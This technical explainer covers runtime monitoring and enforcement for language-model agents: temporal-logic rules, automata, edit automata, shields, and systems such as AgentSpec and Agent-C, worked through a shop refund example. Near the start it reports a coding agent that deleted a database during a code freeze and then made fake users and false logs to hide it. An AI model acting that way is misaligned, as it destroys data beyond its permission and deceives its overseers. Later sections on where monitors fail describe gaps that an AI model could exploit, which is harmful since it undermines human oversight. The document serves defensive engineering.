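# Runtime monitoring of AI agents against approved plans and specifications

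## Agents, plans, specifications and monitors

Runtime monitoring of AI agents means watching an AI system while it works and checking its actions against something a person wrote down or approved beforehand. An agent here is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and taking a series of actions. Most current agents run on a large language model, which is a program trained on text. The model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then writes out what to do next. The agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to outside programs, for example to query a database, make a payment or delete a file. The monitor is a component separate from the agent that observes these actions and checks them during the run.

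People build monitors because tool calls have effects that are hard to undo. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, collected 52 documented incidents involving agents and language models, the latest from January 2026. They report that in one, a coding agent deleted a database during a code freeze (a period when nobody may change the code), then created 4,000 fake users and false logs to hide the deletion. They conclude that training a model to behave well is not enough, and that the software around the model has to enforce safety while the agent runs. The incidents are good evidence that agents do damage, but weaker evidence for this remedy, because Ng and colleagues themselves judged, case by case, which safeguard could have prevented or reduced the harm.

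### The loop and the trace

A customer might tell a shop's refund agent that the kettle from order 4417 arrived broken. The model receives the message, the shop's policy and a list of tools, and writes a request to look up the order. This request is only text until the surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, runs it against the order database and returns the record, which lists one kettle, £45, delivered last Tuesday. The model reads the record and writes its next request, and the cycle repeats until it writes a closing message instead. *VIGIL* (2026), which presents a monitoring system for agents, divides the cycle into selecting a tool, supplying its arguments and consuming the result. In many designs the model also writes a thought before each action, which produces the triples of thought, action and observation that *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues,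 2026) describes in its survey of 38 studies.

The model writes each request only after the previous result has come back, so nobody can know the full sequence of actions in advance. But a monitor can run after the model writes a request and before the harness executes it.

The trace is the ordered record of the run so far. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), it contains each tool the agent invoked, the arguments and the result. For the kettle, it might begin with an order lookup for 4417 that returned "£45 paid", followed by an eligibility check for 4417 that returned "yes". Monitors need this record because many sensible rules depend on what happened earlier. For example, a £45 refund may be allowed only after a positive eligibility check, but the refund request looks the same whether or not the check has happened. *VIGIL* contrasts such rules with ordinary access control, which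 checks each request separately and cannot express conditions on order or history.

Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues point out in a textbook chapter, *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, that the choice of events to record in a trace determines which properties anyone can describe. If the harness logs "refund issued" without the amount, no monitor reading that log can enforce a limit on amounts. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded runs from existing agent-security benchmarks and reached a similar conclusion, that the value of monitoring depended as much on what the traces recorded as on what the rule language could express.

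### Plan against specification

The shop's manager has approved this plan for the refund agent:

1. Look up the order.
2. Check that it is eligible for a refund.
3. Refund at most £200.
4. Email the customer.

An approved plan fixes the steps, with their order and conditions, before the agent begins. The shop also has rules, which hold for any run whatever steps the agent takes:

- Every refund follows an eligibility check on the same order that came back "yes".
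- The refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid for it.
- Emails about an order go only to the address on that order.

A list like this is a specification. Engineers often write the rules as logical formulas so that a program can check them. In the notation that He and colleagues use for airline policies, the shop's eligibility rule comes out roughly as

∀r : Refund. ∃e : Check. e ≺ r ∧ e.order = r.order ∧ e.result = yes

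The formula means that for every refund call r, there is an earlier eligibility check e that concerned the same order and returned yes. It does not limit how often the agent looks at the order or what else the agent does before the refund.

Bartocci and colleagues define a property as a set of traces, and a specification as the text that describes that set. A plan also describes a set of traces, usually a much smaller one. The plan's set does not automatically lie inside the specification's.

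Suppose that after the lookup the agent queries the courier's tracking page to see whether the broken kettle is on its way back. This step is not in the plan, but no rule forbids it, and a conscientious clerk might do the same. A monitor that compares the run with the plan reports a deviation, while one that checks the run against the rules does not.

Now suppose the agent looks up the order, gets a yes, refunds £180 and emails the customer. It took the four approved steps in the approved order, and £180 is under £200, so the run follows the plan exactly. But the kettle cost £45, so the refund breaks the rule on totals by £135.

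The fault there lies in the plan, which was looser than the rules on a point that mattered. A person skimming four sensible lines could easily approve it, but an automatic check can do better. He and colleagues represent a plan as a graph with conditional branches and count it as fully verified only if every path satisfies every rule. Their verifier rejects, for instance, a cancellation plan that checks whether the booking is less than 24 hours old but not whether the passenger has already flown. The refund plan would fail the same kind of check because one of its paths pays £180 for a £45 kettle. Verifying the plan doesn't help with the tracking query, though. A plan is deliberately narrower than the rules, so a monitor that holds the agent to the plan will flag some harmless actions, and somebody has to decide what to do about them.

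### Where a monitor can sit

A checker can inspect a complete plan before the run starts. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 15 worked this way, 8 checked actions during the run, 6 examined the finished trace and 9 had no defined time for checking. Checking in advance stops harm earliest, but most methods for doing so need a finite workflow fixed beforehand, which an agent does not have if it chooses each step based on the last result.

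During a run, the natural time to check a call is just before it executes. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how to do this. The agent proposes a call t while the relevant part of the world is in state s. The monitor suspends the call and computes the state that would follow, s′ = Δ(s, t), where Δ is a function describing the effects of calls. It then applies a policy Π to s′ and gets either Allow or Block. In the kettle example, s includes the sum already refunded on order 4417, which is £0. The proposed call would raise that sum to £180. Π compares this with the £45 paid and returns Block, so no refund is made. The check depends on Δ being right, which is easy for a running total and much harder for, say, the effect of an email on an angry customer.

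Some faults show only in a tool's result. He and colleagues attach a contract to each tool, with one condition on its input and another on its output. For example, a payment tool must take a positive amount and return a confirmation number. If a result breaks the contract, their system aborts the run, because the plan was checked on the assumption that the tool meets its contract.

Other faults don't show up in any single call. If the agent refunds the £45 and then stops without emailing the customer, every action it took was correct, and the omission can be detected only when the run ends. For this reason, He and colleagues check for outstanding obligations at task completion. Ng and colleagues want the harness to accept a task as complete only when the trace contains specific evidence, such as a test run or a log. The model's own claim to have finished would not count. They audited 12 public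 agent systems and harnesses and found that only 2 documented anything of the kind.

Judging an action and acting on that judgement are separate jobs, but researchers name them inconsistently. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, reserve "runtime verification" for detecting violations, which typically leaves the execution alone. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) uses "runtime enforcement" for mechanisms that also control whether an operation goes ahead. Dantas and colleagues found papers calling both "runtime monitoring", and Bartocci and colleagues warn that the community does not agree on its terms. The distinction matters in the shop's case because a monitor that only reports the £180 refund still leaves the shop £135 short.

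### Testing, monitoring and reading logs

A shop can test its agent before release by running it on invented complaints and comparing the outcomes with the correct ones, but this only shows how the agent handles those complaints. Model checking examines every possible run of a system, but it works on a model of the system that someone has to build first, and the number of cases becomes enormous for all but small systems.

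A monitor checks one actual run as it happens. In Leucker and Schallhart's terms, it determines whether a trace w belongs to the set ⟦φ⟧ of traces that the rule φ allows. This often takes much less computation than checking all possible runs, and it doesn't require knowledge of the system's internals. Leucker and Schallhart recommend monitoring where behaviour depends heavily on surroundings that nobody can describe precisely in advance. In 2008 they had adaptive and self-healing software in mind, but the description also fits a language model answering customers fairly well. They call monitoring in the finished product "testing forever". Because a monitor has no information about future runs, it catches a fault only when the agent is about to commit it, in front of a live customer.

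An analyst can make the same comparison later by reading the logs. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses one set of contracts either to block the first action that permanently violates a contract or to judge the complete trace. Checking afterwards adds almost no delay to the agent's work and lets the analyst go back and forth through the record, but it does not recover the £180. It suits a system that the shop already has good reason to trust.

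### Where the idea comes from

The idea of runtime monitoring is about half a century older than language-model agents. In the early 1970s, computer-security engineers proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. It had to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to test completely. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider examined which policies a mechanism can enforce if it observes only the steps of the run, including policies that depend on history, such as a ban on sending messages after reading a file. Runtime verification, which has its roots in model checking, became a named field through a workshop that Bartocci and colleagues date to 2001. Aviation engineers developed runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a controller that nobody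 has fully verified and switches to a simpler, trusted one when necessary. Developers of monitors for language-model agents borrow openly from this work. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* starts from the reference monitor, and *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* adapts Schneider's account to tool calls.

### What a design has to settle

The builder of a monitor must decide what counts as approved, how far the agent may deviate from it, and what happens when the agent exceeds that limit. The refund agent has both a plan and rules, and a monitor could check the agent's actions against either or both.

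A monitor's tolerance band is the range of deviation it accepts before it responds. The band is easy to picture for an amount of money, where the shop might accept a rounding difference of a few pence. It is much less clear for the tracking query. One extra lookup is harmless and forty might mean that something has gone wrong, but the number of lookups is a poor measure of how far a run has drifted from its plan. The system that He and colleagues built has two settings, and neither allows only small deviations from the plan. By default, the plan serves as guidance, the agent may pick any tool, and only a breach of the specification blocks a call. The strict mode allows only the transitions that the plan permits. The tracking query passes under the default and fails under the strict mode.

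The monitor could then refuse the £180 refund and let the agent try again, reduce it to £45, hold it for a member of staff, or shut the agent down. Engineers call a set of interventions ordered by severity a graded response. Shutting the agent down is not always safe, because not every point in a run is a safe state, which is a condition in which someone can leave the system without causing further harm. If the agent stops between the refund and the email, the customer has the money but no explanation, which is tolerable. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a database may cause much worse problems.

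A monitor that blocked every call would prevent every wrong refund, but it would also make the refund agent useless. Dantas and colleagues therefore judge enforcement by the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without violating the specification. In their view, no system yet gives a formally grounded guarantee for whole tasks. They also rate the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as very low certainty, so the numbers behind those claims could change considerably.

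These guarantees depend on assumptions. The argument for prevention in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* holds only if the agent has no route to the payment system that avoids the boundary the engineers have installed. He and colleagues assume that their contracts describe the tools accurately, and they rely on people to compare the formal rules with the written policy. A monitor on a car's speed also depends on assumptions, but physics limits how much the speed can change before the brakes act. By contrast, the total refunded on order 4417 can go from £0 to £180, or to £18,000, in a single call, so a monitor has no intermediate value to observe.

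## What a monitor can decide and enforce from a record of actions

The form of a rule determines what the refund agent's monitor can conclude from a trace. Suppose the shop has written "no refund before an eligibility check on the same order" and "the customer is eventually told". A single refund call made before the check permanently violates the first rule, but no call can violate the second, because the agent might still send the email later.

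### Safety and liveness

The refund rule is a safety property, which means roughly that something bad never happens. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, make this exact. A property P is a safety property if every trace σ outside P has a finite prefix u that nothing can repair:

σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃u ≼ σ. ∀τ ≽ u. τ ∉ P

Here u ≼ σ means that u is a prefix of σ, and τ ranges over all continuations of u. For order 4417, u ends at the unchecked refund. The agent can run the check afterwards, but the trace will still contain a refund issued before the check. The shop's limits on refund totals and email addresses are also safety properties, because no later action can undo a violation.

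"The customer is eventually told" is a liveness property. However badly a run has gone so far, some continuation satisfies the rule:

∀ finite u. ∃τ ≽ u. τ ∈ P

Many rules are neither safety properties nor liveness properties. For example, "No refund before a check, and the customer is eventually told" combines a safety property, which a single call can violate, with a liveness property, which no single call can. Ligatti and colleagues recall that every property can be split into one safety property and one liveness property.

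### Rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, a common notation for such rules, adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The original version describes runs that never end. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, study the version for traces that stop, which suits an agent that finishes its task. For a trace whose last step is n, the main operators work like this:

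| Symbol | In words | True at step i when |
|---|---|---|
| ○φ | next φ | i < n and φ is true at step i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ is true at some step j from i to n, and φ is true at every step from i up to but excluding j |
| ◇φ | eventually φ | φ is true at some step from i to n |
| □φ | always φ | φ is true at every step from i to n |

Let r stand for a refund on order 4417 and c for an eligibility check on 4417 that came back "yes". The obvious formula for the refund rule is ¬r U c, "no refund until a check". It is slightly wrong. "Until" requires the check to happen at some point, so a customer who only asks about delivery would cause a violation. The correct formula also allows runs with no refund at all:

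(¬r U c) ∨ □¬r

The rule is easier to write in a backward-looking form, □(r → ◆c), where ◆ means "at some earlier step". *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) reports that backward-looking logic can express the same rules as forward-looking logic, and that turning its formulas into automata takes exponentially less computation. Translating a forward-looking formula into a backward-looking one takes a lot of computation, though, so the saving depends on writing the rule in the past form from the start.

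Some familiar formulas change their meaning on finite traces. On an endless run, □◇φ means that φ keeps happening. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace it means only that φ is true at the last step. If a shop wrote "always, eventually, an update to the customer" in the hope of regular updates, the rule would require only that the agent's final action be an update. The formula □(r → ◇m), where r is a refund and m is an email to the customer, is still useful on a finite trace because it requires an email to follow every refund before the trace ends.

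### Violated, satisfied, inconclusive

A yes or no is fine for a finished trace, but halfway through a run it can mislead. Immediately after the refund, □(r → ◇m) is false of the trace so far, even if the agent is about to write the email. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore use three verdicts for a rule φ and a trace u observed so far:

- violated, if no continuation of u satisfies φ;
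- satisfied, if every continuation of u satisfies φ;
- inconclusive, in all other cases.

A property is monitorable after a given trace if a monitor might still reach a definite verdict as the trace continues. The definition considers infinite continuations, so □(r → ◇m), which requires every refund to be followed eventually by an email, is not monitorable, even at the start. After any finite trace, the agent could satisfy the property by emailing everyone and issuing no more refunds, or violate it by issuing a refund and never emailing again, so the monitor would always output "inconclusive".

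Bauer and colleagues show that monitors can handle more than safety properties, contrary to what they call a popular belief. One example, for a single order, is the rule "no refund before a check, and the customer gets an email at some point". An early refund violates the rule, and a check plus an email satisfies it. The rule is monitorable because, at any point before a verdict is reached, some possible sequence of further events would settle it. It is not a safety property, because a run can also violate it by continuing forever without an email, and then there is no particular moment at which the violation occurs.

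Real agents usually stop. If the harness reports the end of the run as an event, the monitor can give a definite verdict on every formula in the finite-trace logic, but by then it can no longer block any actions.

### The refund rule as an automaton

Bauer and colleagues also show how to turn a formula into a machine that reads events one at a time and outputs the current verdict. They build one automaton for φ and another for ¬φ, find the states from which an acceptable continuation still exists, and combine the two automata. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but for a standard collection of specification patterns, almost all of their monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions in total.

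The refund rule for order 4417 needs three states:

| Current state | "Yes" from a check on 4417 | Refund on 4417 | Any other event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked (start) | go to Checked | go to Broken | stay | inconclusive |
| Checked | stay | stay | stay | satisfied |
| Broken | stay | stay | stay | violated |

In a good run, the agent looks up order 4417, and the automaton stays in Unchecked. When the eligibility check returns "yes", the automaton moves to Checked. The agent then refunds £45 and emails the customer, and neither event changes the state.

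In another run, the agent looks up order 4417 but then swaps two digits and checks order 4471. The check returns "yes", but for another customer's order, so for 4417 it counts as "any other event" and the automaton stays in Unchecked. When the agent proposes the £45 refund on 4417, the only available transition goes to Broken. A monitor that runs the automaton before each call executes can refuse the refund.

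The automaton would allow a refund of £180, or the same £45 twice, because the rule doesn't limit the amount refunded. It also covers only one order. To cover all orders, the monitor can keep a set C of order numbers, add a number when a check returns "yes", and permit a refund only if its order is in C. Schneider writes his automata in much the same way, using variables instead of a long list of states. C can grow without limit, so the automaton has infinitely many states. Schneider doesn't think this matters in practice, since the policies of real systems need only modest storage.

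### What a monitor can enforce by halting the agent

Schneider proved that a monitor which can only stop the run before a forbidden step can enforce nothing except safety properties.

The proof starts from the fact that the monitor observes one run, so each run must pass or fail the policy on its own. The monitor also has no information about future steps. It must stop a partial trace that is unacceptable now, even if one more step would make it acceptable, because the agent might quit before taking that step. So once a trace fails, all its continuations must count as failures too. The monitor must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Together, these conditions define a safety property.

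Not every safety property is enforceable. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody waits longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A violation occurs at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot prevent it by halting the program, because time keeps passing. The shop would have the same problem with the rule "the customer hears from us within 24 hours". If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by stopping the run, because no further steps occur.

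Ligatti and colleagues show that halting monitors enforce exactly those safety properties that the empty trace satisfies and for which a program can decide whether any given finite trace complies. A program can easily check rules about order numbers and sums of money. "Never send a customer a misleading email" has the form of a safety property, but no program reliably decides which emails mislead. The theorem can't be applied to this rule in a system for language-model agents until somebody replaces "misleading" with a condition that a program can check.

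A monitor that can only halt an agent also cannot make it finish what it started. In Schneider's example, a monitor can ensure that a seller who has taken payment does nothing except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because a seller who stops has broken no rule. Likewise, if a refund agent pays and then stops before sending the email, the monitor cannot make it send the email.

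### Suppressing and inserting actions

A monitor can also drop the offending action and let the program continue. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes how *suppression automata*, which formalize this approach, enforce safety properties without ending the run. In the example of the swapped digits, the harness would return an error for the refund, and the agent could check the right order and try again. Schneider considered a similar option, in which the monitor notifies the program and lets it substitute another step. He found that adding this option to halting would not enlarge the set of enforceable policies. The benefit in the refund example is that more customers get their refund.

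The edit automata of Ligatti and colleagues do enlarge the set. An edit automaton may insert actions of its own as well as suppress the agent's. Its transition function is

δ : Q × A → Q × (A ∪ {·})

The monitor is an automaton whose transition function takes the current state (from the set Q) and the action the agent wants to perform (from the set A). The function returns a new state and either an action to insert or the symbol "·", which means that the monitor suppresses the requested action. To allow an action, the monitor inserts a copy and then suppresses the original. To halt the agent, it suppresses every action from then on.

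Ligatti and colleagues require such a monitor to be sound and transparent. Soundness means that the actions that reach the outside world always satisfy the property. Transparency means that a run that already complied comes out unchanged or at least equivalent. A monitor that blocks everything is usually sound, but not transparent.

The monitor gets this extra power by telling the agent that an action has happened when it has not. Suppose that every refund must come with an email. The monitor can hold back the refund, tell the agent that it went through, and release both actions when the agent asks to send the email. If the agent stops before then, neither action has happened and no rule has been broken. Databases handle transactions similarly.

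This method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties, where an endless trace is valid exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are valid. The class includes every safety property, some liveness properties and some that are neither. It excludes rules whose obligations overlap forever. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that must close every resource it opens. A shop that must email every customer it refunds has the same problem when it serves many customers at once. In the sequence "refund A, refund B, email A, refund C, email B, refund D, …" every customer eventually gets an email, but after the first refund at least one customer is always waiting, so the monitor would hold back the whole sequence forever.

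If every run is finite, all properties are renewal properties. In principle, an edit automaton could then enforce any rule that a program can check and the empty trace satisfies, by holding back actions until the run ends. In practice, a monitor cannot always hold actions back. The refund agent's lookups can go straight through because they change nothing, but its payment tool returns a confirmation number, which the monitor would have to make up if it held back the payment. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for email, where a monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, and later decide that the message never went out. A monitor also cannot insert an action that needs a secret key it does not hold.

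Later work builds these limits into the theory. Basin and colleagues (2012) refine Schneider's setting by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and the construction in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) never suppresses an unsuppressible action. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) raises a practical objection to both Schneider's automata and edit automata. The automaton is both the specification and the enforcement mechanism, so whoever writes the rule must also work out where to suppress and where to insert actions.

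### Shielding

A monitor that judges only the trace so far sometimes acts too late. Suppose a customer cancels an order for a toaster that is still in the warehouse, and the shop has a rule that it never ships goods it has already refunded. The agent refunds the toaster first and plans to cancel the shipment next. The refund breaks no rule, but the warehouse ships the toaster before the agent cancels the shipment. This breaks the rule, and the monitor could not have prevented it at that point because it cannot block the warehouse.

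A shield is a monitor that prevents this by working out in advance which actions leave a safe continuation. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, describe how to compute one from a safety specification and a model of everything in the environment that matters for safety. The computation treats the situation as a game in which the environment tries to bring about a violation. For the toaster it might go as follows:

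1. Mark the state "refunded and shipped" as lost.
2. Mark as lost every other state from which the environment can force a lost state, whatever the agent does. "Refunded and awaiting dispatch" is one, because the warehouse may ship before the agent cancels.
3. Repeat step 2 until no new states turn up.
4. In each remaining state, permit every action that cannot lead to a lost state.

While the toaster is awaiting dispatch, the shield permits a cancellation but no refund. Once the warehouse has confirmed the cancellation, the shield permits the refund. It is as permissive as possible, since it forbids only actions after which the environment could force a violation. A pre-shield removes the forbidden actions from the agent's choices, so the refund tool would not be listed until the confirmation arrived. A post-shield lets the agent choose and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

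A shield's guarantee holds only if its model of the environment is accurate. If the engineer assumes that the warehouse ships only at five o'clock, the shield will allow a refund at half past eleven, and the guarantee fails if a van leaves at noon. Shields work well where the rules of the environment are fixed. Könighofer and colleagues report that Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 safety properties for 31 Atari games and computed shields that looked a limited number of steps ahead. The shielded players were the safest learned agents for these games at the time. Computing a shield in advance takes too much time and storage for large environments and is impossible for partly unknown ones. Könighofer and different co-authors analysed only the next few steps while the agent ran, but with no upper limit on how long the analysis might take. A refund agent can usually wait a few seconds, so the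 delay would matter less than the lack of a model of customers, couriers and banks.

Some researchers use "shield" for a simpler mechanism. Ferrando and Cardoso (2023), in *Failure Handling in BDI Plans via Runtime Enforcement*, put "safety shields" around agents that choose from a library of plans written by a developer. The shield checks each command before it executes and blocks any violation. It then returns the agent, if possible, to the point before the plan began and tries another plan. The shield needs no model of the environment, but it doesn't look ahead, so it would let the toaster refund through. Returning to an earlier point also wouldn't recover money already paid out.

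The newest shields enforce more than safety properties. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026) build shields that handle ω-regular specifications, which include liveness properties, and that adapt during a run when the specification changes or an actuator fails. They tested the shields on benchmarks and intend them for physical machines.

### Hard cases

Suppose the shop lets the agent give goodwill credits of up to £5 without approval, and over a weekend the agent gives £5 to each of 3,000 customers. Every credit is within the limit, but the shop has lost £15,000. "No more than £500 of credits per day" is a safety property, and an automaton that keeps a running total could enforce it by stopping the 101st credit of the day. But the monitor has to carry the total from one conversation to the next, because each of the 3,000 traces contains a single harmless credit, and someone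 must have thought to set the cap. Some gradual harms have no obvious unit to count. An agent might wear a customer down with forty polite requests for another photograph of the kettle, and any limit on such requests is a guess.

A leak can be worse, because there may be no bad trace to find. Suppose the shop keeps a secret list of customers it suspects of fraud, and the agent tells customers on the list that their refund will take five days but tells everyone else two. "Five days" gives the secret away only because other customers hear a different answer, and a monitor that judges one run at a time can't compare the two. Schneider argues that no such monitor can enforce this kind of secrecy exactly. If customers on and off the list hear both answers equally often, nothing leaks, but removing the runs in which listed customers hear "two days" creates a leak. Removing runs can never violate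 a safety property, so this kind of secrecy is not a safety property. A rule that the agent must not treat customers differently because of their surnames has the same structure.

A monitor can instead enforce a stricter policy. Schneider's best-known example, a ban on sending messages after reading a file, prevents this leak if it covers the fraud list. But it also prevents the agent from answering anyone once it has consulted the list, including the honest customers whose refunds it was trying to speed up.

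The theory helps least when an effect is missing from the record. Suppose the agent sets the status of order 4417 to "returned", and the shop's accounting software automatically pays the customer £45. The automaton above stays in Unchecked because no refund call occurred. Schneider warns that a rule about sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending one, including those deep inside the system. Somebody who knows the accounting software would have to add the status change to the definition of a refund. The theorems can't supply that knowledge because they all assume a trace that already contains the relevant events.

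A monitor that can only halt the agent cannot enforce the remaining requirement, "the customer is eventually told", because halting stops the agent from ever sending the email. The shop can partly enforce it by refusing the agent's closing message until the email has gone out, which is essentially the check for outstanding obligations that He and colleagues run at task completion. This check enforces a safety property, "the agent never closes a case before emailing the customer". It does nothing about an agent that crashes or loops without ever trying to close the case.

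The shop could set a deadline, such as requiring an email within 20 calls of the refund. This is again a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by stopping the agent after 19 calls, but that leaves the customer just as uninformed. To ensure that the customer is told, the monitor has to insert an action itself. If the deadline is 24 hours, for example, it can send a standard email shortly before the deadline, even if the agent is no longer running, provided it has the address, a suitable text and access to the mail system.

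## Checking tool calls against written rules

The three-state automaton for order 4417 has no effect until someone writes its rule in a form that software can read and connects that software to the agent's calls. Several research groups have built systems that do this for language-model agents. The systems differ mainly in how much of a rule's meaning they express in a formal language and how much they leave to ordinary code or another language model.

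### AgentSpec: trigger, check, enforce

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement action. The trigger is an event, such as the agent being about to call a tool or about to finish. The check is a list of predicates, which are functions that return true or false. If they are all true when the event occurs, the agent has violated the rule and the enforcement action follows. The shop's refund rule could look like this:

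```
rule @refund_needs_check
trigger
    IssueRefund
check
    !has_eligibility_yes
enforce
    llm_self_examine
end
```

When the agent proposes a refund, AgentSpec holds the call and runs `has_eligibility_yes`, a Python function that the shop's developer must supply. The function searches the trace for an eligibility check that returned "yes" for the order in the proposed refund. The exclamation mark in the rule means "not", so the rule fires when the function finds no such check. In the run with the swapped digits, the trace contains a "yes" for 4471 but none for 4417, so the rule fires. The action `llm_self_examine` then sends the model a prompt that identifies the rule it was about to break and requests a different step, so the agent can check the right order and try again. The developer could instead write `stop` to end the run, `user_inspection` to ask a person for approval, or `invoke_action`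 to run a prepared action.

A limit on refund amounts needs a separate rule, because AgentSpec fires a rule only when all its predicates are true. Adding the predicate "the amount exceeds what the customer paid" to this rule would weaken it, since AgentSpec would then stop only refunds that were both unchecked and too large.

A shop manager could read the refund rule without training, but it contains almost nothing about eligibility. The logic that the automaton made explicit, including the check that the order numbers match, is now inside a Python function that nobody has verified. If the developer forgets to compare the order numbers, the text of the rule looks the same and the refund on 4417 goes through.

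Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on three kinds of agent. The first writes and runs code, and they gave it 750 risky instructions from the RedCode-Exec benchmark, 30 for each of 25 types of risk. Their results by category add up to 422 attempts to run code, of which hand-written rules flagged 333. In two categories, with 58 attempts between them, the rules flagged nothing because the agent's code did not contain the flaw in question. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91% of attempts, which fits the paper's claim of "over 90%". Detection varied by category, and the rules flagged only 3 of 25 attempts involving side-channel vulnerabilities, where a program leaks secrets through things like its timing. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of the 333 through as harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

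The second agent controls a household robot arm. On 250 risky tasks spanning ten hazard categories, AgentSpec stopped the agent from carrying out any hazardous instructions. Without it, the agent carried out 78.57% of the instructions that involved breaking or dropping things. AgentSpec also lowered success on safe tasks from 58.62% to 54.26%. The third agent drives a car, and with AgentSpec it obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios.

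The checks are fast, averaging 2.83 milliseconds for the code agent and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, while whole runs lasted 25.4 and 9.82 seconds. A rule that waits for a person or another model call takes much longer. Wang and colleagues list overfitting as a threat to their results, since the rules might work better on the benchmark than in real use. They developed the rules on a tenth of the risky cases and tested them on the rest, which helps guard against this, but the test cases still came from the same categories of risk.

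### Agent-C: ordering rules and a logic solver

AgentSpec leaves the order of events to the developer's code. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, put it into the rule language itself. In the notation of their system, Agent-C, the refund rule is roughly

Before(refund(order = o₁), True, f: check(order = o₂), o₁ == o₂ && output(f) == "yes")

This requires every refund on an order o₁ to have an earlier check, f, on the same order that returned "yes". The word True means the rule applies to all refunds. Rules can also use read-only functions, which the tool developers provide, to look up facts missing from the trace, such as who owns an order.

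When the model proposes a call, Agent-C proceeds as follows:

1. It reads the tool's name and arguments from the model's output and looks up any facts that the rules need.
2. It adds the call to the trace τ and translates both the trace and the specification Ψ into first-order logic.
3. It asks Z3, an automated logic solver, whether ⟦τ⟧ ∧ ⟦Ψ⟧ is satisfiable, which means that at least one way of continuing and ending the run would obey every rule.
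4. If the answer is yes, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another, up to a fixed number of attempts.

For the refund on 4417 after a check on 4471, the solver finds no solution, because no later event can put a check on 4417 before the refund. In Bauer and colleagues' terms, Agent-C blocks a call when the verdict would be "violated" and allows it when the verdict is "inconclusive".

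With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, Agent-C can return to the start of the faulty call and regenerate from there. Commercial providers do not provide the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of text to process grows with each attempt.

Agent-C comes with a proof that if a trace complied with the specification before a call, it still complies after any call that Agent-C lets through. Here, "complies" means only that the run can still end in a way that satisfies the specification. Suppose another rule requires an email after every refund, and the agent pays the £45 and tries to finish without sending one. Agent-C detects the missing email and marks the run as having ended in error. The guarantee for complete runs covers only those that end without an error, so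 the customer may still get no email. The design also assumes that nothing else changes the tools' data while the agent runs, which would often be false in a shop where staff and the warehouse edit the same orders.

The tests used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer with a request. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. For each setting, the researchers added 17 tasks in which the customer tries to get something forbidden. Their "utility" measure is the rate at which the agent completes tasks while complying with the policy.

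| Guard | Conformance to policy, average over open-weight models | Utility on retail tasks, Qwen3-32B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.79% | 25.52% |
| DynaGuard (a language model as judge) | 73.8% | 9.57% |
| AgentSpec | 82.27% | 37.39% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.31% |

Stronger models conformed more often without a guard, in 77.4% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. Agent-C raised both to 100%. Utility also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. If these figures pool all 165 ordinary tasks, each gain is only six or seven tasks, so it is safer to conclude only that Agent-C did not make these models less useful.

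Agent-C refuses every call that breaks the encoded rules, so its 100% conformance to those rules follows from the proof, and the experiment mainly confirms that the software works. The comparison with AgentSpec also depends on how well Kamath and colleagues wrote the rules for a competing system. They argue that AgentSpec cannot express conditions on the tools' data. A developer could probably check that data in a Python predicate, but the check's correctness would again depend on unverified code.

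Agent-C's speed is harder to judge. In their review, Dantas and colleagues compared six enforcement systems and found that only AgentSpec's developers had reported its overhead in milliseconds. They list Agent-C's overhead as "not quantified".

### VeriGuard: proving the policy code in advance

A shop that doesn't trust its developer's Python function could try to prove the function correct before the agent ever uses it. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, automate this. A language model reads a safety request in ordinary language, together with a description of the agent, and writes two things: a policy function p and a set of conditions that p has to meet. Another component looks for ambiguities and puts questions to the user. The system then generates tests and revises the code until it passes them. Finally, a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove

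{C_pre} p {C_post}

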